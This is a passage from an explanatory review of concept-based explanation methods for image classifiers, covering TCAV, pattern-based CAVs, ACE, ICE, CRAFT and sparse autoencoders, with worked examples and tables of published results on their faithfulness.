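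The best recent result for LRP comes from outside image classification. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares explanation methods on three networks that process gene activity in cells, and LRP is the most faithful on all three. But the researchers chose the combination of LRP rules for each network using the same faithfulness evaluation that they used to compare the methods. Some of LRP's lead may come from this tuning, so a user who applies standard rules to a new classifier can't count on the same advantage.

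## How does TCAV measure a concept's influence on a class?

Unlike the backward attribution methods, TCAV works with the activations of a single layer and doesn't trace the prediction back to the pixels. The calculation is short, and the main difficulty is finding a direction in that layer that really represents the concept.

### From example pictures to a score

To test "striped" for the class "zebra", a user goes through these steps:

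1. Collect pictures that show the concept, a set of random pictures, and photographs of zebras.
2. Choose a layer and record its activations for the concept pictures and the random pictures.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept side. This is the CAV.
5. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move along the CAV.
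6. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

The concept pictures can come from any source, including outside the network's training data. They don't have to show zebras, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of the network's categories.

A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its boundary is therefore flat, and the vector of weights is perpendicular, or normal, to it. Dividing this vector by its length gives a CAV of length 1, written $v$.

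For step 5, Kim and colleagues split the network in two at layer $l$. The lower part, $f_l$, turns a photograph $x$ into activations, and the upper part, $h_{l,k}$, turns the activations into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity is a directional derivative, which one gets by multiplying the gradient and the CAV number by number and adding the products:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v$$

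The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs, $X_k$, with a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

Take a layer with only two neurons, and suppose the classifier's weights are 4 and 3. Their length is 5, so the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). Four zebra photographs give these results:

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
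| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0) | 0.08 + 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 | −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. Photograph 1 counts the same as photograph 3, although its sensitivity is more than 27 times as large. Kim and colleagues note that another measure could take size into account. The average sensitivity here is 0.57, and nearly all of it comes from photograph 1.

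The gradients differ between photographs because the layers after the chosen one are nonlinear. If nothing nonlinear follows the chosen layer, every photograph has the same gradient, and the score for a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) leave out such layers for this reason in *Explaining Explainability*.

### Testing a score against chance

A linear classifier will produce a CAV for any two sets of pictures, including two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept pictures and a new batch of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter of the scores would explain, and halve the significance threshold to correct for multiple tests.

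The paper's test compares a concept's scores with 0.5 because scores from many random pairs of picture sets should average about 0.5. If the two sets in a pair swap roles, the CAV reverses, positive sensitivities become negative, and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. With only a few random sets, the average may be somewhat higher or lower. The released TCAV code allows for this by comparing the concept's scores with the scores of random CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues use this version with 30 CAVs per concept, and find that the random average is often very close to 0.5. But if a concept and the random CAVs both average 0.6 in some layer, the concept may be significant under the paper's test but will not be under the code's.

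Passing either test is only modest evidence of a concept's influence. With 500 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5, so even a tiny departure from chance is statistically significant. The test also shows only that the score is stable when the random pictures change. All the runs use the same concept pictures, and a different set of striped pictures might give a different score.

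The test does remove some bad results. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, Kim and colleagues got a high score for "dotted" on zebras. The CAVs that produced this score failed the test, and among those that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept.

The CAVs of related concepts overlap. For example, a CAV for brown hair made against random pictures will partly represent hair in general. To adjust for this, the user can make a relative CAV by training the linear classifier on one concept against another, such as striped pictures against dotted and meshed ones. The TCAV score then measures how often moving from dots and meshes towards stripes raises the class score.

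A relative score can rank concepts, but a low one doesn't show that a concept is irrelevant. With two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.9 for brown hair over black means 0.1 for black over brown. Black hair might still raise the class score in every photograph, but by less than brown hair does.

### The first results

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results matched common sense. For example, "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For "dumbbell", arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier pictures generated from a network's neurons, which showed dumbbells with an arm attached. Other results suggested social bias in the training photographs. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong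 ball".

The researchers also studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for a sign they do not use. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This is consistent with the network often mistaking grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

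These findings made TCAV attractive, but nobody had independently established what the networks were using, so the main evidence for the scores was their plausibility. Kim and colleagues also ran the controlled test with captioned photographs, and the scores closely matched the approximate ground truth. Later work has examined the CAV itself more closely.

### A CAV can separate pictures and still point the wrong way

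The classifier in step 3 looks for the direction that best separates two sets of pictures. TCAV needs the direction in which the activations move when a picture gains more of the concept. These directions can differ, as a layer with two neurons again shows. Let $c$ be the amount of the concept in a picture and $d$ something unrelated, such as the brightness of the background, and suppose the activations are

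$$a_1 = c - 0.75\,d, \qquad a_2 = d$$

Adding more of the concept changes only $a_1$, so the true concept direction is (1, 0). But $a_1$ alone is an unreliable guide to the concept, because a bright background lowers it too. The classifier can do better by using $a_2$ to cancel the background:

$$0.8\,a_1 + 0.6\,a_2 = 0.8\,c - 0.6\,d + 0.6\,d = 0.8\,c$$

The CAV from the earlier example, with weights (0.8, 0.6), recovers the concept perfectly here. Its second weight serves only to remove the background.

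Now suppose the class score depends only on $a_2$, with a gradient of (0, 1) for every photograph. Adding the concept has no effect on the score, so the sensitivity along the true direction is zero. The sensitivity along the CAV is 0.6 for every photograph, which gives a TCAV score of 1. The significance test does not detect this error, because new random pictures with similar backgrounds will produce the same tilted CAV.

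Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use the term "distractor" for anything in the activations unrelated to the concept, including random noise and traces of other concepts. In a two-dimensional simulation, they built a model whose output did not depend on the concept, then rotated the distractor. The sensitivity along the usual CAV changed with the distractor's angle, although the model and the concept stayed the same.

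They propose a different calculation, the pattern-based CAV. The usual classifier predicts the concept label from the activations, whereas a pattern-based CAV comes from predicting each activation from the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, this reduces to the difference between two averages:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}$$

Here $\bar a^{+}$ is the average activation vector for pictures with the concept, and $\bar a^{-}$ is the average for pictures without it. If the background is equally bright on average in both sets, $d$ cancels in the difference. The difference then points along (1, 0), so the sensitivity is zero and the false result disappears.

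The pattern-based CAV also avoids a problem of scale. If one neuron's activations are a thousand times larger than another's, a logistic classifier needs only a tiny weight for it, so the usual CAV has only a small component along that neuron even when it carries the concept. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the activations first improves the usual CAV, but the pattern-based CAV still matches the true direction better.

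To find the true direction in real networks, they made pairs of images with and without a concept and took the difference in activations. The concepts were a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts of computer-generated birds. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than CAVs from classifiers in every convolutional layer of VGG-16, on all three datasets. CAVs from classifiers were better at detecting the concept, as the two-neuron example suggests.

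For the birds, one body part defined each class and the others varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum distance on all three networks tested, while classifier-based CAVs did so only on ResNet18. This result is weaker than it seems because the measure ignores direction, so a score of 0, which would wrongly mean that wings count against the winged class, rates as highly as a score of 1. The score is also not quite the original TCAV score, because it is computed over images that contain the concept rather than images of the class.

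A more practical test used CAVs to retrain networks to stop relying on the timestamp. Before retraining, LRP placed 62% of VGG-16's relevance on the timestamp. Retraining with pattern-based CAVs reduced this to 26%, compared with 54% to 60% for CAVs from four kinds of classifier. But on ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based method lowered the share by only two or three percentage points.

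The difference of averages can also mislead, because it includes any distractor that comes with the concept. Suppose the concept pictures have brighter backgrounds, so that $d$ averages 1 in them and 0 in the others, while $c$ also differs by 1. The difference is then (0.25, 1), or about (0.24, 0.97) after scaling to length 1. The sensitivity of the class score along this direction is 0.97, which is worse than the 0.6 from the tilted CAV. Pattern-based CAVs deal only with distractors that average out between the two sets of pictures, and Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work.

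### The example pictures decide what the concept means

A CAV represents whatever distinguishes the user's example pictures from the others, which may not be the concept she named. Kim and colleagues made a CAV from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. A class score that is sensitive to this CAV might therefore be sensitive to clothing.

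Nicolson and colleagues deliberately produced a similar mixture. They generated images containing four coloured, textured shapes and trained networks to recognise classes such as "striped triangles", which depend on texture and shape but not colour. When every combination was equally common, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. They then trained a network on images in which only triangles could be red, and "red" also got a high score. They use the term entanglement for cases like this, where the CAV for one concept also represents another.

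They think it unlikely that the network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. That isn't conclusive, because anything red in this dataset is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence and still recognise blue triangles by their shape. The example pictures for "red" contained only combinations found in the dataset, so the only red things they showed were triangles. A CAV made from them would partly represent triangles, whatever the network had learned about colour.

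Concepts can also be entangled when they exclude each other. Each shape had only one colour, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". A high score for "red" may therefore partly reflect the absence of blue.

A CAV also depends on which pictures are used as examples without the concept. In a study of melanoma, Nicolson and colleagues made CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. With random pictures as the negative set, the classifiers used to make the CAVs were 50% to 65% accurate. Using pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the resulting CAVs made little sense. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", probably because both used the same negative pictures.

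The TCAV scores from these CAVs nevertheless looked reasonable. Many were consistent across layers, and the irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. A user who looked only at the scores would probably have accepted them, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used the same ResNet18, trained to recognise scenes, to compare CAVs for the same concept made from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. They measured the agreement between two CAVs by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They measured how well a CAV detects its concept by the AUC, the chance that the CAV ranks a random picture with the concept above a random one without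 it.

| Concept | Cosine similarity | Angle between the CAVs | AUC, Pascal | AUC, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | −0.024 | 91° | 82.8% | 92.6% |
| bag | 0.006 | 90° | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| pole | 0.059 | 87° | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| box | 0.086 | 85° | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| ceiling | 0.267 | 75° | 93.0% | 96.6% |

The average similarity over 32 concepts was about 0.08, so the two CAVs for a typical concept were about 85 degrees apart. Both were good detectors, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. They advise using example pictures that resemble the network's training data.

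Nearly perpendicular CAVs can still give the same TCAV score. For example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are perpendicular, but a class with gradient (0, 1) gets a score of 1 from both. Because CAVs for a label such as "bag" can be nearly perpendicular, the label doesn't identify a single direction in a network, so users who report a TCAV score also need to report the pictures used to define the concept.

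The deeper problem is confounding: the concept occurs together with something else, and the pictures alone cannot show which of the two the network responds to. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) replaces the CAV with an intervention. For a concept $C$ that is present (1) or absent (0), it defines the effect on the classifier's output $f$ for an image $I$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

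The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over images, and "do" means setting the concept rather than selecting images that already have it. Photographs selected for stripes will include many zebras and the grassland behind them, whereas adding or removing stripes in an image does not change the grassland. In the two-neuron example, raising $c$ from 0 to 1 with the background fixed leaves $a_2$ and the class score unchanged. The causal effect is zero, which is correct even when bright backgrounds and the concept usually occur together.

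CaCE also measures how much the output changes between the concept's absence and its presence, so it is closer to a contribution than to TCAV's sensitivity to a tiny change. But its definition assumes a process that can generate images with or without the concept. This is easy for a timestamp, whereas doing it for irregular streaks in a skin lesion requires building a reliable image generator, and any unintended change the generator makes to the picture will be included in the measured effect.

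### Where the concept appears

A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, with a list of numbers for each position in the image. TCAV joins these lists into one long vector, so a CAV has separate weights for each position. If the stripes in the example pictures are always on the right, the CAV may represent "stripes on the right".

Nicolson and colleagues tested this with a class defined as "striped triangles on the left". The TCAV score was high for stripes on the left, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from that of random CAVs. This difference was informative because the class depended on position. But a TCAV score would mislead a user who thought she was testing stripes in general when her photographs all showed them in the same place.

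This problem is fairly easy to detect. Nicolson and colleagues put the CAV's weights back into the grid and calculate their overall size at each position. If the sizes are similar across the grid, the CAV covers the whole image. In the melanoma study, the weights for "dark borders" were concentrated at the top, although a dark border can appear on any side. Flipping the example pictures at random only partly solved the problem, because the weights remained lopsided even though the classifier's accuracy improved.

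### When layers disagree

A user has to choose a layer, and there is no obvious choice. Early layers work poorly for complex concepts, and even layers where the classifier separates the concept well can give conflicting scores.

The ReLU between two layers shows why their CAVs cannot match exactly. Suppose moving along the CAV in the first layer adds 1 to a neuron's weighted sum. The output rises by 1 if the sum was 2, rises by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and stays at zero if it was −3. No fixed change in the second layer can reproduce all three results. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match for every input requires the step from one layer to the next to be linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly after each move along the CAV. A trained network is unlikely to meet that condition.

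TCAV requires much less than an exact match, because it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. To see how often layers agree, Nicolson and colleagues checked whether the layers' scores fell on the same side of the random average. Their consistency measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on the generated shapes and 0.87 for six classes and 16 concepts in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The layers rarely split evenly, doing so in 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively. But in 23% and 14% of cases the measure was 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the majority.

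Layers can conflict even on simple conclusions. TCAV results from one late layer of the ResNet-50 suggested that stripes raise the score for "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes for these classes, although the classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in all the layers tested. In the melanoma study, a ruler in the picture appeared to raise the malignancy score in one layer and lower it in another, although the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues recommend making CAVs in several layers, which reveals such conflicts but doesn't show which layer's result to trust.

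He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the conflict by combining the layers' CAVs into one global concept activation vector. First, a small network for each layer compresses its CAVs to a common length and learns to restore them. A second network then learns to bring CAVs for the same concept together across layers and keep them apart from random ones. Finally, an attention-based network merges them into the global vector. To calculate what they call TGCAV scores, He and colleagues convert this vector back into a direction in each layer and apply the usual TCAV formula.

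They tested three networks. The table gives the average score across layers for the class "zebra", with the standard deviation across layers in brackets.

| Network | Concept | TCAV | TGCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | striped | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.699 (0.042) |
| GoogLeNet | zigzagged | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.503 (0.027) |
| GoogLeNet | dotted | 0.463 (0.218) | 0.373 (0.019) |
| ResNet50V2 | striped | 0.593 (0.073) | 0.597 (0.050) |
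| ResNet50V2 | zigzagged | 0.578 (0.051) | 0.597 (0.049) |
| ResNet50V2 | dotted | 0.470 (0.063) | 0.479 (0.046) |
| MobileNetV2 | striped | 0.601 (0.145) | 0.600 (0.017) |
| MobileNetV2 | zigzagged | 0.618 (0.095) | 0.628 (0.031) |
| MobileNetV2 | dotted | 0.484 (0.130) | 0.408 (0.021) |

The scores agree much better across layers, most clearly in GoogLeNet. But the third stage trains the merging network to reduce the variance of the scores across layers, so a lower standard deviation mainly shows that the training worked. It isn't evidence that the new scores are more accurate, since a method that returned 0.5 for every concept in every layer would have no variance. A second term in the training objective guards against such constant scores by keeping the merged vector similar to the original CAVs. Without such terms, the scores do collapse to about 0.5.

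The averages are a better guide to whether the explanation has improved, and they are mixed. In GoogLeNet, "striped" stands out more clearly from "zigzagged" than before. In ResNet50V2 the two are tied, and in MobileNetV2 "zigzagged" is still slightly ahead. Zebra stripes can look zigzagged, so this order may be right, but agreement between layers can't show whether it is. GCAV also starts from CAVs made with ordinary linear classifiers and one set of example pictures. If the CAVs in every layer are biased towards the same distractor, the merged vector can be too. And if the layers represent different aspects of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, making their scores more alike hides that difference.

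He and colleagues also tested the effect of tampering with the example pictures. They altered pictures of dots so that their activations in one GoogLeNet layer resembled those for stripes. In that layer, the TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the TGCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The gap was smaller when averaged over all layers, with TCAV rising from 0.46 to 0.75 and TGCAV from 0.37 to 0.53. The attack targeted a single layer, which favours a method that combines several layers, and the test covered only one concept and one class.

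## How does ACE find concepts that nobody has named?

TCAV can only test concepts that its user thinks of. Someone studying how a network recognises basketball photographs might collect examples of balls, hoops and wooden floors but never think of the players' clothes. ACE, developed by Ghorbani and colleagues, instead takes candidate concepts from the class's own photographs. It still uses TCAV to measure their importance, so a high score for an ACE concept describes sensitivity to a small change.

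### From photographs to ranked clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and 50 training photographs of each.

ACE first divides each photograph into patches called superpixels, using SLIC, a fast algorithm that tends to place borders where colour and brightness change. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments. The largest segments can capture whole objects, the middle ones parts of objects, and the smallest ones textures and colours. This gives 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 for a class of 50 photographs.

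ACE then resizes each segment to the input size of Inception-V3, ignoring its original proportions, and fills the space around it with a uniform grey that the network receives as zero. It runs the resulting image through the network and records the activations in a late layer called mixed_8. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and found that this one gave the best compromise between recognising similar textures and recognising similar objects.

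ACE groups the segments with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, here 25, and assigns each segment to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its segments and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops the rest as outliers.

Some clusters are tight but irrelevant. A single lawn in one police van photograph can supply many similar segments of grass, although grass is not typical of police vans. ACE therefore keeps a cluster only if it meets one of three conditions:

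- its segments come from more than half of the photographs;
- they come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more than 50 of them;
- there are more than 100 of them.

The last two conditions presumably apply to the segment counts before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments. TCAV then uses the segments in each remaining cluster as concept pictures, and the user receives the clusters in order of their scores.

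### Do people recognise the concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted the segments in a cluster to look alike and to mean something to people. To test the first property, they showed about 30 participants sets of six pictures and asked which one did not belong. Participants found the odd one out in 99% of the questions built from ACE concepts and 97% of those built from hand-labelled concepts. Both results are too close to perfect to show which concepts are more coherent.

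In a second test, 30 participants chose which was more meaningful, four segments from one ACE cluster or four random segments from the same class. They picked the cluster 95.6% of the time, and then described it in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

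That disagreement matters because ACE returns clusters of pictures without names. A user who calls a cluster "face" and one who calls it "person" will draw different conclusions from the same TCAV score.

### Basketball without the ball

Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 new photographs from the same classes to test whether the highly ranked concepts mattered. They segmented the photographs, matched each segment to the most similar concept, and then added or removed concepts in order of importance. Adding just the five most important concepts brought accuracy to about 80% of its original level. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly.

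Removing or adding concepts in random order had less effect, which supports the ranking. But removing a concept also leaves grey patches, which may partly cause the drop in performance. Removing an important concept that covers a large area, such as an animal's skin, also removes more of the picture.

The test with scattered pieces on a blank background does not rely on removal. For more than half of the 100 classes, the network labelled over 40% of these pictures correctly. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time.

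Many of ACE's rankings matched common sense. For police vans, the lettering on the van was important but the asphalt beneath it was not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats. Most surprisingly, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball for basketball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them, so a network could learn to rely on jerseys without making many mistakes in training.

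The ranking uses TCAV scores, so it does not show that the network ignores the ball, or even that jerseys contribute more than the ball to the score of a typical photograph. The scattered pictures give stronger evidence that jerseys influence the prediction, because the network still classified pieces of jersey as "basketball" without the rest of the game.

### The cost of cutting up photographs

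An isolated piece of jersey, enlarged and surrounded by grey, looks unlike anything in the training photographs. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) warn in *CRAFT* that the grey filling can bias the activations and therefore the clusters. Two segments might fall into the same cluster because their outlines against the grey are similar, even if their contents are not.

Resizing also removes information about scale. Ghorbani and colleagues count it as a success that ACE clustered two car windows together although one was twice the size of the other. But losing scale can hide important features in factory inspection, which Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) study in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*. The size of a hole in a manufactured part, for example, may determine whether it is a defect or part of the design. Superpixels also cause a problem in these images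 because they cut along edges, which separates a bent or broken edge from the surroundings that would identify it.

SPACE cuts photographs into square tiles and selects the ones that a heatmap marks as important. It repeats each tile to fill the input picture, which keeps the tile's contents at their original size. The resulting picture, such as one pinhole repeated in a grid, is still unlike the training data.

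The user's settings also affect the result. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, keeps the three levels of segmentation by default but uses the layer mixed4c and 10 clusters. Users can change all of these settings. No setting is correct for every class. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Fewer clusters might have merged them into "sea", but might also have merged other concepts that the network treats differently. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents the three surfaces differently.

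*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* reports that ACE occasionally returned clusters with no clear meaning, although none was among the five most important for any class. ACE can only find concepts that occupy a segment of the image, so it will miss an arrangement, such as wheels below windows, if no segment contains it.

### From clusters to mixtures

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that the cluster centres are (4, 2) for hide and (2, 4) for grass. A piece of a photograph that shows both has activations (5, 4). It is closer to the hide centre, so k-means counts it as hide and the grass disappears. But the activations are exactly one hide vector plus half a grass vector:

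$$(5, 4) = 1 \times (4, 2) + 0.5 \times (2, 4)$$

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for descriptions of this kind. If each row of a matrix $A$ contains the activations for one piece of a photograph, NMF finds a small set of concept vectors $V$ and the amount $U$ of each concept in each piece, so that

$$A \approx U V^{\top}, \qquad U \geq 0,\; V \geq 0$$

Because the amounts cannot be negative, concepts can only add to each other, so NMF tends to find parts. The user still has to choose the number of concepts.

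*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) describes ICE, a method that uses NMF to factorise the activations at each position of a late convolutional layer. ICE doesn't use segments, so the network receives only whole photographs, which avoids grey filling and resizing.

ICE can also be used to measure what the explanation leaves out. ACE keeps at most 1,000 of its 7,250 segments, and nobody can reconstruct a prediction from them. With ICE, researchers can multiply $U$ by $V^{\top}$, feed the rebuilt activations into the rest of the network and compare the new prediction with the original. When Zhang and colleagues did this, k-means preserved the predictions worst. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, preserved them best, with NMF close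 behind.

But people found PCA's directions hard to understand. In an experiment, 157 participants looked at photographs, each with one concept highlighted, and chose which of five sets of examples matched that concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and photographs | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
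| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF came first each time, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The k-means version clustered ICE's activations rather than ACE's segments, so the experiment compares ways of grouping activations and does not test ACE as a whole.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat k-means, PCA and NMF as solutions to the same problem under different constraints. When they extracted concepts from different subsets of the photographs, k-means gave the most consistent results, followed by NMF, with PCA far behind.

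### CRAFT

CRAFT also uses NMF, but starts from rectangular crops of photographs. Networks are often trained on crops, so these are more natural inputs than segments on a grey background. CRAFT selects photographs by the network's prediction instead of their label, so its explanations can cover the network's mistakes. In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". Fel and colleagues interpreted the crops for the two most influential concepts as dirt and ski pants, which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow.

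If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can split it into narrower sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorising their activations again in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested these sub-concepts with an odd-one-out task in which all five crops came from the same class. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Other participants were right 61% and 67% of the time. These scores are much lower than the 99% for ACE, but the tasks were different, and an odd crop from the same class may be harder to spot.

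CRAFT replaces the TCAV score with a measure called the total Sobol index. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records the class score $Y$ each time. The index for concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The top line is the average variation that remains when only concept $i$ can change. Suppose that $Y = 2m_1 + m_2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the multipliers of two concepts. The first concept then has an index of 0.8 and the second 0.2. TCAV would give both a score of 1, because increasing either one always raises the class score.

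Fel and colleagues compared the two rankings on more than 100,000 images. Removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores, and adding them in Sobol order raised it faster.

They also tested whether the concepts helped people predict a network's answers. Participants studied photographs with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new photographs. The table gives their accuracy divided by that of people who had studied without explanations. For a fair comparison with ACE, the table uses a version of CRAFT that shows only the concepts for the class.

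| Task | ACE | CRAFT, class concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.15 | 1.38 |
| Types of leaf | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.78 | 0.88 |

CRAFT did better each time, but on the foxes both explanations left people worse at predicting the network than no explanation at all.

*FACE* (2025) also finds that ACE scores well below ICE and CRAFT when concepts are added or removed, this time on a ResNet-34. The paper's own method, which uses NMF and also tries to preserve the network's predictions, scored highest.

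### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few concepts from a long list. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a list of amounts $z$, most of which are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations:

$$\hat{x} = zD$$

Each row of $D$ is a concept vector. A common version of the sparse autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest concept amounts and sets the others to zero. $D$ can contain more concepts than the layer has neurons, and one autoencoder can cover all the classes, whereas ACE, ICE and CRAFT analyse each class separately. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for large vision models because they can be trained with the same tools as other networks.

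Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn substantially different concepts, so it is hard to know which concepts belong to the classifier. *Archetypal SAE* tries to solve this by requiring each concept vector to be a weighted average of representative activations found by k-means. Its concepts were much more similar from one run to the next.

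Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this similarity to how the runs started. Every run used the same k-means centres as its initial concepts, so the lists were identical before training. When the runs had different random starts, the distance between their concepts fell to about 0.35 with the new constraint and 0.17 without it, where zero means identical. This test used activations from a small language model.

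They also found that cosine similarity can mislead in vision models, because activations often share a large average component that makes any two concept vectors near that average look alike. Among k-means centres from the vision model DINOv2, the mean cosine similarity was 0.298, but it fell to about zero once they subtracted the average. A user who finds the same concept in two runs therefore needs to know how the runs started and how the concepts were compared.

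### Can the concepts reproduce the classifier's scores?

A concept list can be clear and stable but still describe the classifier badly. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, test this by trying to calculate the classifier's output from the explanation. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies the amount of each concept in a photograph, $p_{i,k}$, by the importance that the explanation gives it, $\alpha_{i,k}$, and adds up the results for class $i$:

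$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

The calculation is deliberately simple because readers who see a list of concepts and their importances have to do a similar one in their heads. ICE's own test rebuilds the activations and then runs the rest of the original network on them. It never uses the importances, so they could be wrong without affecting the result.

SURF compares the calculated scores with the real ones for all classes. It also converts both sets of scores into probabilities and measures the error as half the sum of their absolute differences. If the classifier gives 90% to "zebra" and 10% to "horse", and the explanation gives 60% and 40%, the error is 0.3. The largest possible error is 1.

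Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on a perfect explanation taken from the classifier's own final weights. Replacing the importances with random ones raised the probability error from 0 to 0.862, and randomizing the concepts as well raised it to 0.883. With only the importances randomized, the explanation still got a perfect score on ICE's test.

They then tested seven extraction methods on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class. MCD describes each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD adds a segmentation model to make the concepts easier to recognise. CDISCO finds concepts by singular value decomposition, which is related to PCA, and ConceptSHAP finds them by trying to preserve the network's accuracy. The second column shows how often the class predicted from the explanation matched the classifier's prediction.

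| Method | Same class chosen | Probability error | Mean error in class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
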